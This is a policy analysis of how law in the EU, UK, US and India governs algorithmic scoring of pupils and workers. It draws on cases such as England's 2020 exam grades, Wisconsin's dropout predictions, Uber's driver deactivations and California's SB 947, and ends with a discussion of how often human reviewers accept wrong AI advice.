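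The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the GDPR may still prohibit a system that these bans don't cover. For instance, software that looks for signs of depression in pupils' essays would produce health data about children.

### Schools in England

England has no single law on AI in schools. Most of what the Department for Education has published is non-binding guidance on generative AI. Under that guidance, teachers remain responsible for anything they produce with these tools. In training materials from June 2025, the department suggests using AI marking only for low-stakes work, such as quizzes and homework, and checking the results. Its product safety standards cover areas such as filtering, monitoring and privacy. *Keeping children safe in education*, which schools must take into account by law, refers to these standards. None of this gives schools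 a detailed test for whether to predict how a pupil will do, so they have to rely mostly on the data protection rules.

Public exams and state school admissions have firmer rules. Ofqual said in April 2024 that an exam board that used AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its regulations, which require human judgement. The School Admissions Code, which is binding, generally forbids a school with too many applicants from choosing between them using reports from previous schools about their behaviour, attendance, attitude or achievement. The same rule would apply to a score calculated from those records.

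### Pupil records in the US and tracking in India

The main US law on pupil records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), covers schools that receive federal education funding. Parents can inspect their child's records and ask for corrections, and the school generally needs their consent to disclose the records to outsiders. Exceptions include disclosure to "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest. FERPA controls who sees the records but barely regulates what the school infers from them, so a school can calculate a dropout score from its own data without asking anyone.

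The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies rather than schools. An online service aimed at children under 13 must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects their personal information. Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. The Commission did not add that arrangement to the binding rule when it amended the rule in 2025. Neither federal law gives a family the right to have a human review a prediction.

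India's rule is stricter, but its exemption for schools covers most early warning systems. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. It prohibits organisations from tracking children, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertising at them, and it requires a parent's verifiable consent to use their data. The rules issued in November 2025 exempt schools that track pupils for educational activities or for their safety, though schools must still not use data in a way that is likely to harm a child's well-being. These duties do not take effect until May 2027.

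### England's 2020 exam grades

The UK government cancelled the summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the exam boards used a statistical model to predict the spread of grades for each school and subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking then determined which student got which grade.

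If the model predicted two A grades in a college's biology class of 20, the student ranked third would get a B at best, even when the teacher had good reason to expect an A. An unusually strong class at a school with weak past results was therefore unlikely to get grades that reflected its ability.

Ofqual had a serious reason for adjusting the grades. Teachers' estimates would have raised the share of A* grades at A-level from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Without an adjustment, students with cautious teachers would have lost out to students with generous ones.

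The model lowered 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Of 274,566 students, 192,376 (70%) had at least one grade changed, and for 92% of those students every change was downwards.

Some schools escaped much of this because the model gave more weight to teachers' estimates in groups of fewer than 15 students, for which its predictions were unreliable. This exception was technically sensible, but it favoured schools that could afford small classes. About 8% of entries from independent (fee-paying) schools were in small groups, compared with 0.6% of those from sixth form colleges. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points on 2019 at independent schools and by 0.2 points at sixth form colleges. Ofqual attributes such differences mainly to the small groups.

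Whether the model was biased against poorer students is disputed. Carr (2020) reported in *A-level results 2020* that their grades fell more than those of better-off students. Ofqual found no evidence of bias, and reported in *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall. The answer depends partly on which grades one looks at, because the gap between teachers' grades and calculated grades was larger for better-off students at A and A* and larger for poorer students at lower grades.

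The accuracy figures were not very reassuring either, because a university place can depend on one grade. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects.

Ofqual told the ICO that the grading process involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board officers took part. *A-levels and data protection* (2020), a post on an information law blog, noted that this appeared to contradict Ofqual's own privacy assessment. The teachers had supplied estimates and rankings but could not change a calculated grade before students received it. Ofqual's argument would therefore be weak under the ICO's current draft guidance, which does not count supplying data as meaningful involvement.

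On 17 August, four days after results day, students received the higher of their two grades. For 97.8% of A-level entries, that was the teacher's original estimate. The correction followed a public outcry rather than a check built into the process. Ofqual concedes in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) that the approach "did not command public confidence".

### Dropout prediction in Wisconsin

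Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. The system used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race, family income and features of the school. It labelled a pupil "high risk" if the estimated chance of finishing on time, plus a margin of error, was below 78.5%. About 11% of pupils received that label each year. High school counsellors used the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first.

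The system ranked pupils reasonably well. Among about 215,000 pupils, nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. But most pupils in the high-risk group graduated. The news organisation The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported that nearly three quarters of the predictions for that group were wrong.

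A high-risk flag was not necessarily a mistake if the pupil went on to graduate, because the flag may have brought help that the pupil needed. The data cannot distinguish these pupils from those who never needed help. Missed cases are easier to interpret. The graduation rates imply that only about half of the pupils who did not graduate on time had been labelled high risk, and that more than a third had been labelled low risk.

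To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the label. They estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, which is consistent with a substantial benefit or with none. The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported that the system had "no effect", a stronger claim than the paper's conclusion.

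The system also treated racial groups differently. White pupils who scored around 35 out of 100 graduated at the same rate, 80%, as non-White pupils who scored around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk. The Markup found that wrong predictions were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils. The two findings are compatible because a group with more low scores can receive more wrong flags even if its members wait longer for help than White pupils at equal risk.

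Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They built one model with all the available data and another with only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the other. Both rates were well below 100%, so the researchers argue that help that raised graduation by 5 percentage points would produce about as many extra graduates in either group.

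The school-based method overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of pupils were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The researchers also warn that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are. Still, a school that has been told to avoid profiling children wherever possible should check whether extra staff in the right places would work as well.

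Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) called this a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs, and did not mention accuracy or bias.

### Whether early warning helps

The case for early warning is that schools without it also miss children. Marzano Research's *Recommendation 1 Summary WWC Practice Guide Preventing Dropout in Secondary Schools* (2025) argues that schools that concentrate on pupils already far behind can miss those just starting to fall behind. A quiet pupil whose attendance drops slowly may not worry any single teacher. Regular checks of every pupil's records could catch this and also reveal that a whole class is failing.

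The objection is that flags can be wrong and can do harm. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of such systems in higher education, illustrates both mistaken flags and missed students with the example of an adviser who has a list of 40 flagged students. One of them is managing well, so the flag uses up a scarce appointment and suggests to her that she does not belong. Another student, in his first semester, is struggling to study in his third language. The system does not flag him because earlier international students did well, so it scores him as likely to succeed.

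Wisconsin students told The Markup that the high-risk labels were stigmatising and discouraging. Teachers may also expect less of a pupil whose name is marked in red, although the Wisconsin evidence for this is testimony rather than measurement. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) describes a university system that tries to reduce the harm by hiding the labels from students and offering help with a specific difficulty, such as mathematics. This probably reduces stigma, but students cannot challenge a label they don't know about.

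Randomised trials have found some benefits. In one, 73 US high schools either adopted an early warning system for a year or waited. According to the American Institutes for Research's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students*, 10% of pupils in the schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the others, and 21% failed a course, compared with 26%. The trial found no detectable effect on suspensions, average grades or credits earned. The institute both developed the system and ran the trial.

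*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver and colleagues, 2019) reports a second trial, which gave schools a half-time staff member to monitor the warning signs and arrange help. Across 41 schools, the trial found no significant effect on its main measures, attendance rates and credits earned, although fewer pupils were chronically absent. Both trials tested flags together with organised support, so they provide little evidence about the effect of flagging pupils alone.

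The benefits may also go to pupils who need them less. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024) summarises Yusuf Canbolat's study of a school district with more than 80,000 pupils. Early warning reduced chronic absence among better-off pupils by 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, but had no significant effect among disadvantaged pupils. Alerting a school to a child's absence does not remove practical causes such as the family having no car.

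*This Intervention Cut Course Failures by a Third. How It Works* (Peetz Stephens, 2025) reports larger improvements, with course failures falling by 32% and chronic absence by 28% over two years in more than 50 schools. But these are changes over time, and absence had soared during the pandemic, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The trials are a better guide, and they support a modest reduction in absence. Nobody has shown convincingly that early warning raises graduation rates.

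### Pasco County's list of children

In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of 420 children it thought could "fall into a life of crime", in the words of its own manual. The office had combined school records on grades, attendance and discipline with child welfare records and its own files. The data covered schools with more than 30,000 pupils.

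The system rated children in 16 categories. It rated a child "at risk" in a category for a single D grade, three absences in a quarter, having been abused, or having witnessed violence at home. The sheriff's office did not tell the children or their parents. The schools superintendent said he hadn't known the office was using school data in this way.

The office replied that it used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, and that the list was also meant to identify children at risk of truancy, self-harm or becoming victims. But its manual did not mention those other risks and encouraged deputies stationed in schools to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, told the newspaper that links between childhood trauma and crime were "extremely weak" and that using them to predict what individuals would do contradicted the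 science.

Privacy experts also doubted that the arrangement was legal. Under FERPA, deputies stationed in schools can count as school officials, but they generally cannot pass pupils' records to the rest of their department or use them in an investigation unless a parent gives permission or there is a court order or an emergency. The sheriff's office said its access was lawful.

The courts never settled that question. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, reports that the sheriff, sued over deputies' harassment of people on a target list, admitted repeated constitutional violations and agreed not to resume his "predictive policing" programme. The newspaper had described the list as a separate effort based on criminal histories and social networks. Many of the people on it were under 18, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which brought the case, and three of the four plaintiffs were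 parents of listed children. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* notes that a later federal settlement with the school district did not directly address the sheriff's programme.

In the EU, the AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling would probably cover an AI system that produced a list like this. The ban might not cover a simple points system, because the Act applies only to AI, but data protection law would still apply.

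### Help or a closed option

Pasco's schools collected grades and attendance to find pupils who needed help, and the sheriff used the same records to look for future criminals. A smaller change of purpose happened in Wisconsin, where scores estimate a pupil's chance of graduating on time. The scores do not measure violence, but The Markup found that middle schools in Racine once used them to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom.

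What the school does with a flag therefore matters as much as how accurate the flag is. When the tool wrongly flags 90 of 1,000 pupils, offering tutoring to every flagged pupil wastes up to 90 places and may embarrass some families. Keeping flagged pupils out of an advanced course instead denies 90 children an opportunity they would have used well. Offering the tutoring might still be reasonable because it reaches the 80 pupils who do need help, but excluding pupils from the course is very hard to defend.

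The law follows this distinction only roughly. Offering extra help that a family can decline is less likely to be a significant decision than refusing a child a place, but both need the impact assessment. A school should also decide in advance who may see the flag, when it expires and what other uses are forbidden, because a flag created for tutoring can still be on file when someone is deciding which pupils to exclude.

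Predictions used to deny a child an option are also harder to correct. If a flagged pupil gets tutoring, the school later finds out how the pupil did, although it cannot be sure how much the tutoring helped. But a pupil kept out of the advanced course never takes its exam, so the school has no result that could show the prediction was wrong.

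## Deciding whether staff and job applicants may be scored

Employers in the EU, the UK and the US may generally score staff and job applicants. The rules on using the scores vary, and are strictest when someone could lose their job. In the table, "exception" means one of the three in Article 22 of the GDPR, and "safeguards" means those in Article 22C of the UK GDPR.

| Stage | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
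| Screening applicants | High-risk system; automatic rejection needs an exception | Automatic rejection allowed with safeguards | Allowed within discrimination law; some states and cities require notices or audits |
| Allocating work | High-risk if based on behaviour or traits; significant automated decisions need an exception | Allowed, with safeguards if automated and significant | Few limits outside California's privacy rules |
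| Setting pay | Probably high-risk; significant automated decisions need an exception | Allowed, with safeguards if automated and significant | Few limits outside Colorado and California |
| Rating performance | High-risk; no inferring emotions from face or voice | Allowed, with safeguards if the rating alone decides something significant | Allowed; California bans AI that infers employees' emotions |
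| Disciplining and dismissing | Automatic dismissal needs an exception; a human must decide for platform workers | Allowed with safeguards, but unfair dismissal law applies | Few federal limits on private employers; California requires human corroboration from July 2027 |

The EU AI Act lists two groups of employment uses as high-risk. The first is recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements. The second is making decisions about promotion, dismissal and the terms of work, monitoring and evaluating staff, and allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Software that saves the best jobs for couriers it rates as reliable falls into the second group, but software that offers a delivery to the nearest courier probably doesn't.

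From December 2027, under the agreed postponement, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty does not give workers a veto, although national law may go further. In Germany, for example, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

### Screening applicants

Employers' main argument for scoring applicants is that they receive too many applications to read. Reading 5,000 applications at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours, and a recruiter who stops after the first 500 also treats the rest unfairly. Employers also argue that software is more consistent, because it applies the same criteria to everyone, while human screeners differ from one another and get tired.

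But consistency also spreads mistakes. If one of ten recruiters wrongly marks people down for a career break, about a tenth of the applicants with a career break are affected. If the software does it, all of them are, and so may be applicants to every other employer that uses the same product. Rejected applicants, like pupils kept out of an advanced course, have no later results that could reveal the mistake. A human reviewer may not correct the bias either, since people in experiments have followed biased hiring advice.

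In the EU, an employer that rejects applicants automatically will usually have to show that the automation was necessary for a contract. Consent is a weak alternative because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. In the UK, an employer will offer the required safeguards only if it realises that it is making automated decisions. The ICO's recruitment study of March 2026 covered more than 30 employers, and many of them said they were using decision support when they were probably making automated decisions. Their rejected applicants may not have known that they could ask for human intervention.

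US discrimination law applies to a score as it does to any other selection test. A test that excludes far more people of one race or sex can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless it is relevant to the job. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, saying that employers using its recruitment tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

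No federal law requires employers to tell applicants about a score or have a person check it. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of some hiring tools. Starting in January 2027, Colorado will presume that a score influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it.

### Allocating work and setting pay

A system that allocates all of a worker's rides or deliveries can determine their income, even though any single one makes little difference. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It treated the automated allocation of rides, calculation of prices and rating of drivers as automated decisions.

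The ruling on Uber's allocation and pricing was about access to information, not whether Uber could run the system. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, the court ordered Uber to give drivers their data within a month, in enough detail to understand or challenge a decision. Uber was slow to comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023, with a €584,000 penalty.

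The Dutch foundation WIE International is now challenging the pay system itself. In its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, it claims that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement, and that no exception in Article 22 applies. Economists working for the foundation estimated that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are provisional and come from one side of a lawsuit. By the same estimate, about half of the drivers did not lose out.

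Uber and similar companies could argue that they cannot price millions of rides by hand. An ordinary employer would find it harder to make that argument about pay, because employers set wages long before such software existed. In the UK, the factory in the ICO's example could keep the system that sets each worker's pay by predicted productivity, but it would have to tell workers about the decisions and give them a human review if they asked. California's privacy rules count both work allocation and pay as significant decisions.

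### Monitoring staff

Performance scores depend on monitoring, which has become much cheaper. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of *AB 1883* (2026) that employers can build vast files on their workers, and said that people should not have to give up privacy to get a job.

The law that followed, AB 1883, is narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect employees' *neural data*, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The text sets no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed in 2026. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $500.

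California's ban on inferring emotions is wider than the EU's in one respect, because California's definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect communications, while the EU's ban is limited to biometric data. Software that analyzes employees' messages to judge whether they are angry would probably break California law but not the AI Act's ban. But the California law protects only employees, not applicants, and it still lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", a term it does not define.

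The enacted bill still lets an employer record keystrokes, locations and idle time and turn them into a score, as long as the tool does not infer emotions or collect neural data. The text therefore does not support the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), which described the bill as severely restricting productivity monitoring. A separate California law on warehouse quotas places some limits on how employers use such figures. According to a California Senate committee analysis, an employer may not punish someone for missing a quota that leaves no time to use the toilet.

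UK law has no equivalent ban on inferring emotions, but employers that monitor staff need a lawful basis for using the data. If the monitoring is likely to pose high risks, they must assess those risks before it starts.

### Scoring teachers by their pupils' test results

In the 2010s many US school districts rated teachers partly with *value-added models*. These statistical models try to separate a teacher's effect on pupils' test results from everything else that affects them. A typical model works as follows:

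1. It predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores and sometimes from facts such as family income.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the pupil's actual score.
3. It averages these differences across the teacher's pupils.
4. It moves the average towards zero, because a small class can do well or badly by chance.

The size of the last adjustment depends on the number of pupils. If *T* is the variance of teachers' true effects, *E* is the variance of pupils' scores around their predictions and *n* is the number of pupils, then:

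estimated effect = average difference × *T* / (*T* + *E*/*n*)

Suppose teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and pupils' scores vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of 8 points. *T* is then 4 and *E* is 64. For a class of 25, the multiplier is 4 / (4 + 2.56), or 0.61. If the class scores an average of 3 points above its predictions, the teacher's estimated effect is about 1.8 points.

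Chance alone would move the average for a class of 25 by about 1.6 points in a typical year, nearly as much as the real differences between teachers. A perfectly average teacher's class would score at least 1.6 points below its predictions about one year in six. With 75 pupils over three years the multiplier rises to 0.82, but more data does not remove every error. If a headteacher regularly gives one teacher the most disruptive pupils, and the model has no data on behaviour, it will keep attributing the effect of their behaviour to the teacher.

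Teachers' scores have proved unstable from year to year. In *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (2009), McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues found that the correlation between Florida teachers' scores in one year and the next was 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. A correlation of 1 would mean that teachers kept exactly the same relative positions. Some of the change may have been real, since teachers have better and worse years. In *Error Rates in Measuring Teacher and School Performance Based on Student Test Score Gains* (2010), Schochet and Chiang estimated that systems comparing teachers with the average would have error rates of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three.

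The scores contain useful information. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff found in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014) that pupils of high-scoring teachers were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. But a measure can predict average results across thousands of pupils and still be too noisy to justify dismissing a particular teacher.

Houston's school district used a commercial model called EVAAS in decisions about teachers' jobs. SAS, which owned the model, treated the method as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores, and an expert working for the teachers could not reproduce them. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, so the district was reluctant to correct mistakes.

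The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal court ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that its claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public body takes away a job in which someone has a protected interest. The court rejected the argument that using the scores was irrational, since the Constitution lets governments use fairly crude tools. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores the teachers could not verify.

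The ruling therefore did not make value-added scoring illegal, and its reasoning does not protect staff of private companies. But a headteacher asked to review an EVAAS score would, like the teachers, have had no way to check it.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about the decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

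The case began in France, where more than 170 drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations.

Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as when a driver seemed to have taken a detour to inflate the fare, were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It also said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

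That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it can't be used to estimate how many drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud. Automatic suspensions can protect passengers because they are fast, but even a brief suspension stops a driver's income from Uber. The authority said a person should have looked at these decisions first.

The fine is large partly because the authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates the fine at about 1.85% of turnover, below the maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final court decision. PPC Land argues that the proposed changes to Article 22 would have changed the analysis. They would make it easier to claim that an automatic suspension was necessary for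 a contract, but Uber would still have had to provide safeguards and inform drivers.

### When Uber did have reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber explained that its software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

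On 4 April 2023 the court held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that the risk team was in Kraków and that Uber could not give examples of cases it had decided after talking to the driver, or say how many there were. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that a lower court had accepted the human review, but the appeal court found it was little more than "a purely symbolic act".

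The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before deactivating the account. The court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview can produce evidence that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer was willing to change the decision.

### The Platform Work Directive

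The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR for people who work through apps such as Uber, including the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 10 of the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The three exceptions in Article 22 do not apply, so a platform cannot argue that an automatic suspension was necessary for the contract.

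The directive also requires platforms to have enough people overseeing these systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing or punishing them for doing so. Most laws lack this last protection, although a reviewer who often disagrees with the system may worry about their own job. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how the systems' individual decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it.

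Some uses of data are banned even if a human makes the decision. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, collect data while workers are not working or offering to work, or predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union.

No similar EU-wide rule covers ordinary employees. In the UK, an employee who qualifies for protection against unfair dismissal can challenge a dismissal if the employer lacked a fair reason or acted unreasonably. Tribunals take into account a code from Acas, the public conciliation service, under which employers should investigate, hold a meeting and offer an appeal. An employer that skipped these steps because a system had already scored the employee would probably lose.

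### California's SB 947

Most private employers in the US can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so SB 947 changes California law substantially. Newsom signed it on the same day as AB 1883, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It covers public and private employers but only disciplinary and termination decisions, so it does not require human review of hiring, scheduling or pay. It also probably excludes most app-based drivers, whom California law treats as contractors.

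Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system, but may rely *primarily* on its output if a human corroborates the decision. The statute does not define either word. An earlier bill used the same distinction, and Fisher Phillips' *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace* pointed out that there was no clear guidance on where sole reliance ended and primary reliance began.

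Suppose that a warehouse system flags an employee for repeated safety violations and recommends dismissal:

- If a manager approves the recommendation without checking anything, the employer has relied solely on the system and broken the law.
- If the recommendation is the main reason for the dismissal, the manager must first corroborate it, for example by interviewing witnesses.
- If the manager dismisses the employee mainly because of a separate investigation and the flag played a small part, the employer does not need to corroborate the flag.

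The boundary between the second and third cases matters more than the one between the first two. An employer that corroborates nothing breaks the law in both of the first two cases, while one that did not rely primarily on the system also avoids the duty to notify the employee. Employers will therefore want to describe their systems as minor influences. But once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the law requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

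The reviewer can corroborate the output with supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer could still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

The statute's weak point is that it lets the reviewer instead use the data that produced the output. Checking that data can catch a calculation error but not an error in the data itself. If a faulty sensor recorded the safety violations, the score will still match the records behind it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version as requiring "independent corroboration", but the enacted text does not contain the word "independent". Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the statute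 also sets no requirements for the reviewer's training or authority.

An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and name a contact for questions. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A union agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

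The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored SB 947 and AB 1883. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The Farm Bureau complained that the bill regulates low-risk uses. That objection is hard to accept for dismissals, but a written warning for lateness also counts as discipline, and the paperwork may seem excessive in that case.

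Employers won some changes. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) explains that the new bill dropped a requirement to tell workers before using a system. The February 2026 version would have banned systems that predict employees' future behaviour. The enacted law narrows this to a ban on predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it. A California employer may therefore still score its staff on how likely they are to resign.

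School districts count as employers under SB 947, so a district that dismissed a teacher mainly because of a value-added score would need to corroborate the score. If the reviewer only rechecked the pupils' test results, the score could be calculated correctly and still reflect one unlucky class. Lesson observations would be a better check if the observer had not seen the score first.

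## How often reviewers accept wrong AI advice

Human review corrects a system's mistakes only if reviewers disagree with the system when it is wrong. In experiments, people have followed between less than a tenth and well over half of the wrong advice. Some of this variation reflects real differences between tasks and people, and the rest comes from how researchers calculate the rate. The same behaviour can produce a rate of 3% or 20%, depending on what they divide by.

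### Measuring automation bias

The most direct measure is *harmful switching*. Each participant judges a case alone, sees the advice, and then judges the case again:

harmful switching = (cases first judged rightly and then changed to match wrong advice) / (all cases first judged rightly in which the advice was wrong)

Suppose a recruiter decides which of 200 applicants to interview, then sees a tool's recommendation on each one and decides again.

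| | Recruiter right at first | Recruiter wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong | 30 cases, 6 changed to match the tool | 10 cases |
| Tool right | 120 cases | 40 cases, 24 changed to match the tool |

The rate of harmful switching is 6/30, or 20%. This leaves out the ten cases in which the recruiter and the AI were both wrong, because the recruiter had no right answer to give up. Dividing the six cases by all 40 wrong recommendations gives 15%, and dividing them by all 200 applicants gives 3%.

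The tool still reduced total errors in this case, from 50 to 32. The recruiter corrected 24 mistakes and made six new ones.

A high agreement rate does not by itself show how often reviewers accept wrong advice. The tool in the example was right in 160 cases out of 200. A recruiter who caught every one of its mistakes would agree with it 80% of the time, and so would one who accepted all 40 wrong recommendations and rejected 40 right ones. If a tool is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it almost always, and so will one who accepts every recommendation without opening a file.

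In many experiments, participants see the advice and the case together, so they make no first judgement before seeing the advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that the most common measure was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. That rate means little without a control group that judges the same cases without advice. If 30% of people working alone reject a capable applicant, and 45% do so after a tool wrongly recommends rejection, the tool accounts for 15 of the 45 percentage points.

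A control group is also useful when people judge twice, because some would change their minds on a second look even without advice. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered plan for an experiment on marking, includes such a group. Some teachers get no suggested grade, and others get one from an AI. The researchers make some of these suggestions wrong.

Asking for a first judgement can change the result, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Measured rates of harmful switching may therefore underestimate how often reviewers accept wrong advice when they see the score as soon as they open the file.

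For judgements on a scale, such as marks, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Weight of advice measures how far a suggestion moves someone's judgment. If a teacher would give an essay 70, sees a suggested mark of 50 and settles on 60, the weight is (60 − 70) / (50 − 70), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the teacher ignored the suggestion, and a weight of 1 means the teacher adopted it. Whether the move was a mistake depends on how good the advice was.

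### Early results from flying and medicine

In Skitka's flight simulation, published in 1999, students followed about 65% of the automated aid's wrong instructions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review found clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong computer advice at rates of 6% to 11%. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong by themselves would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice.

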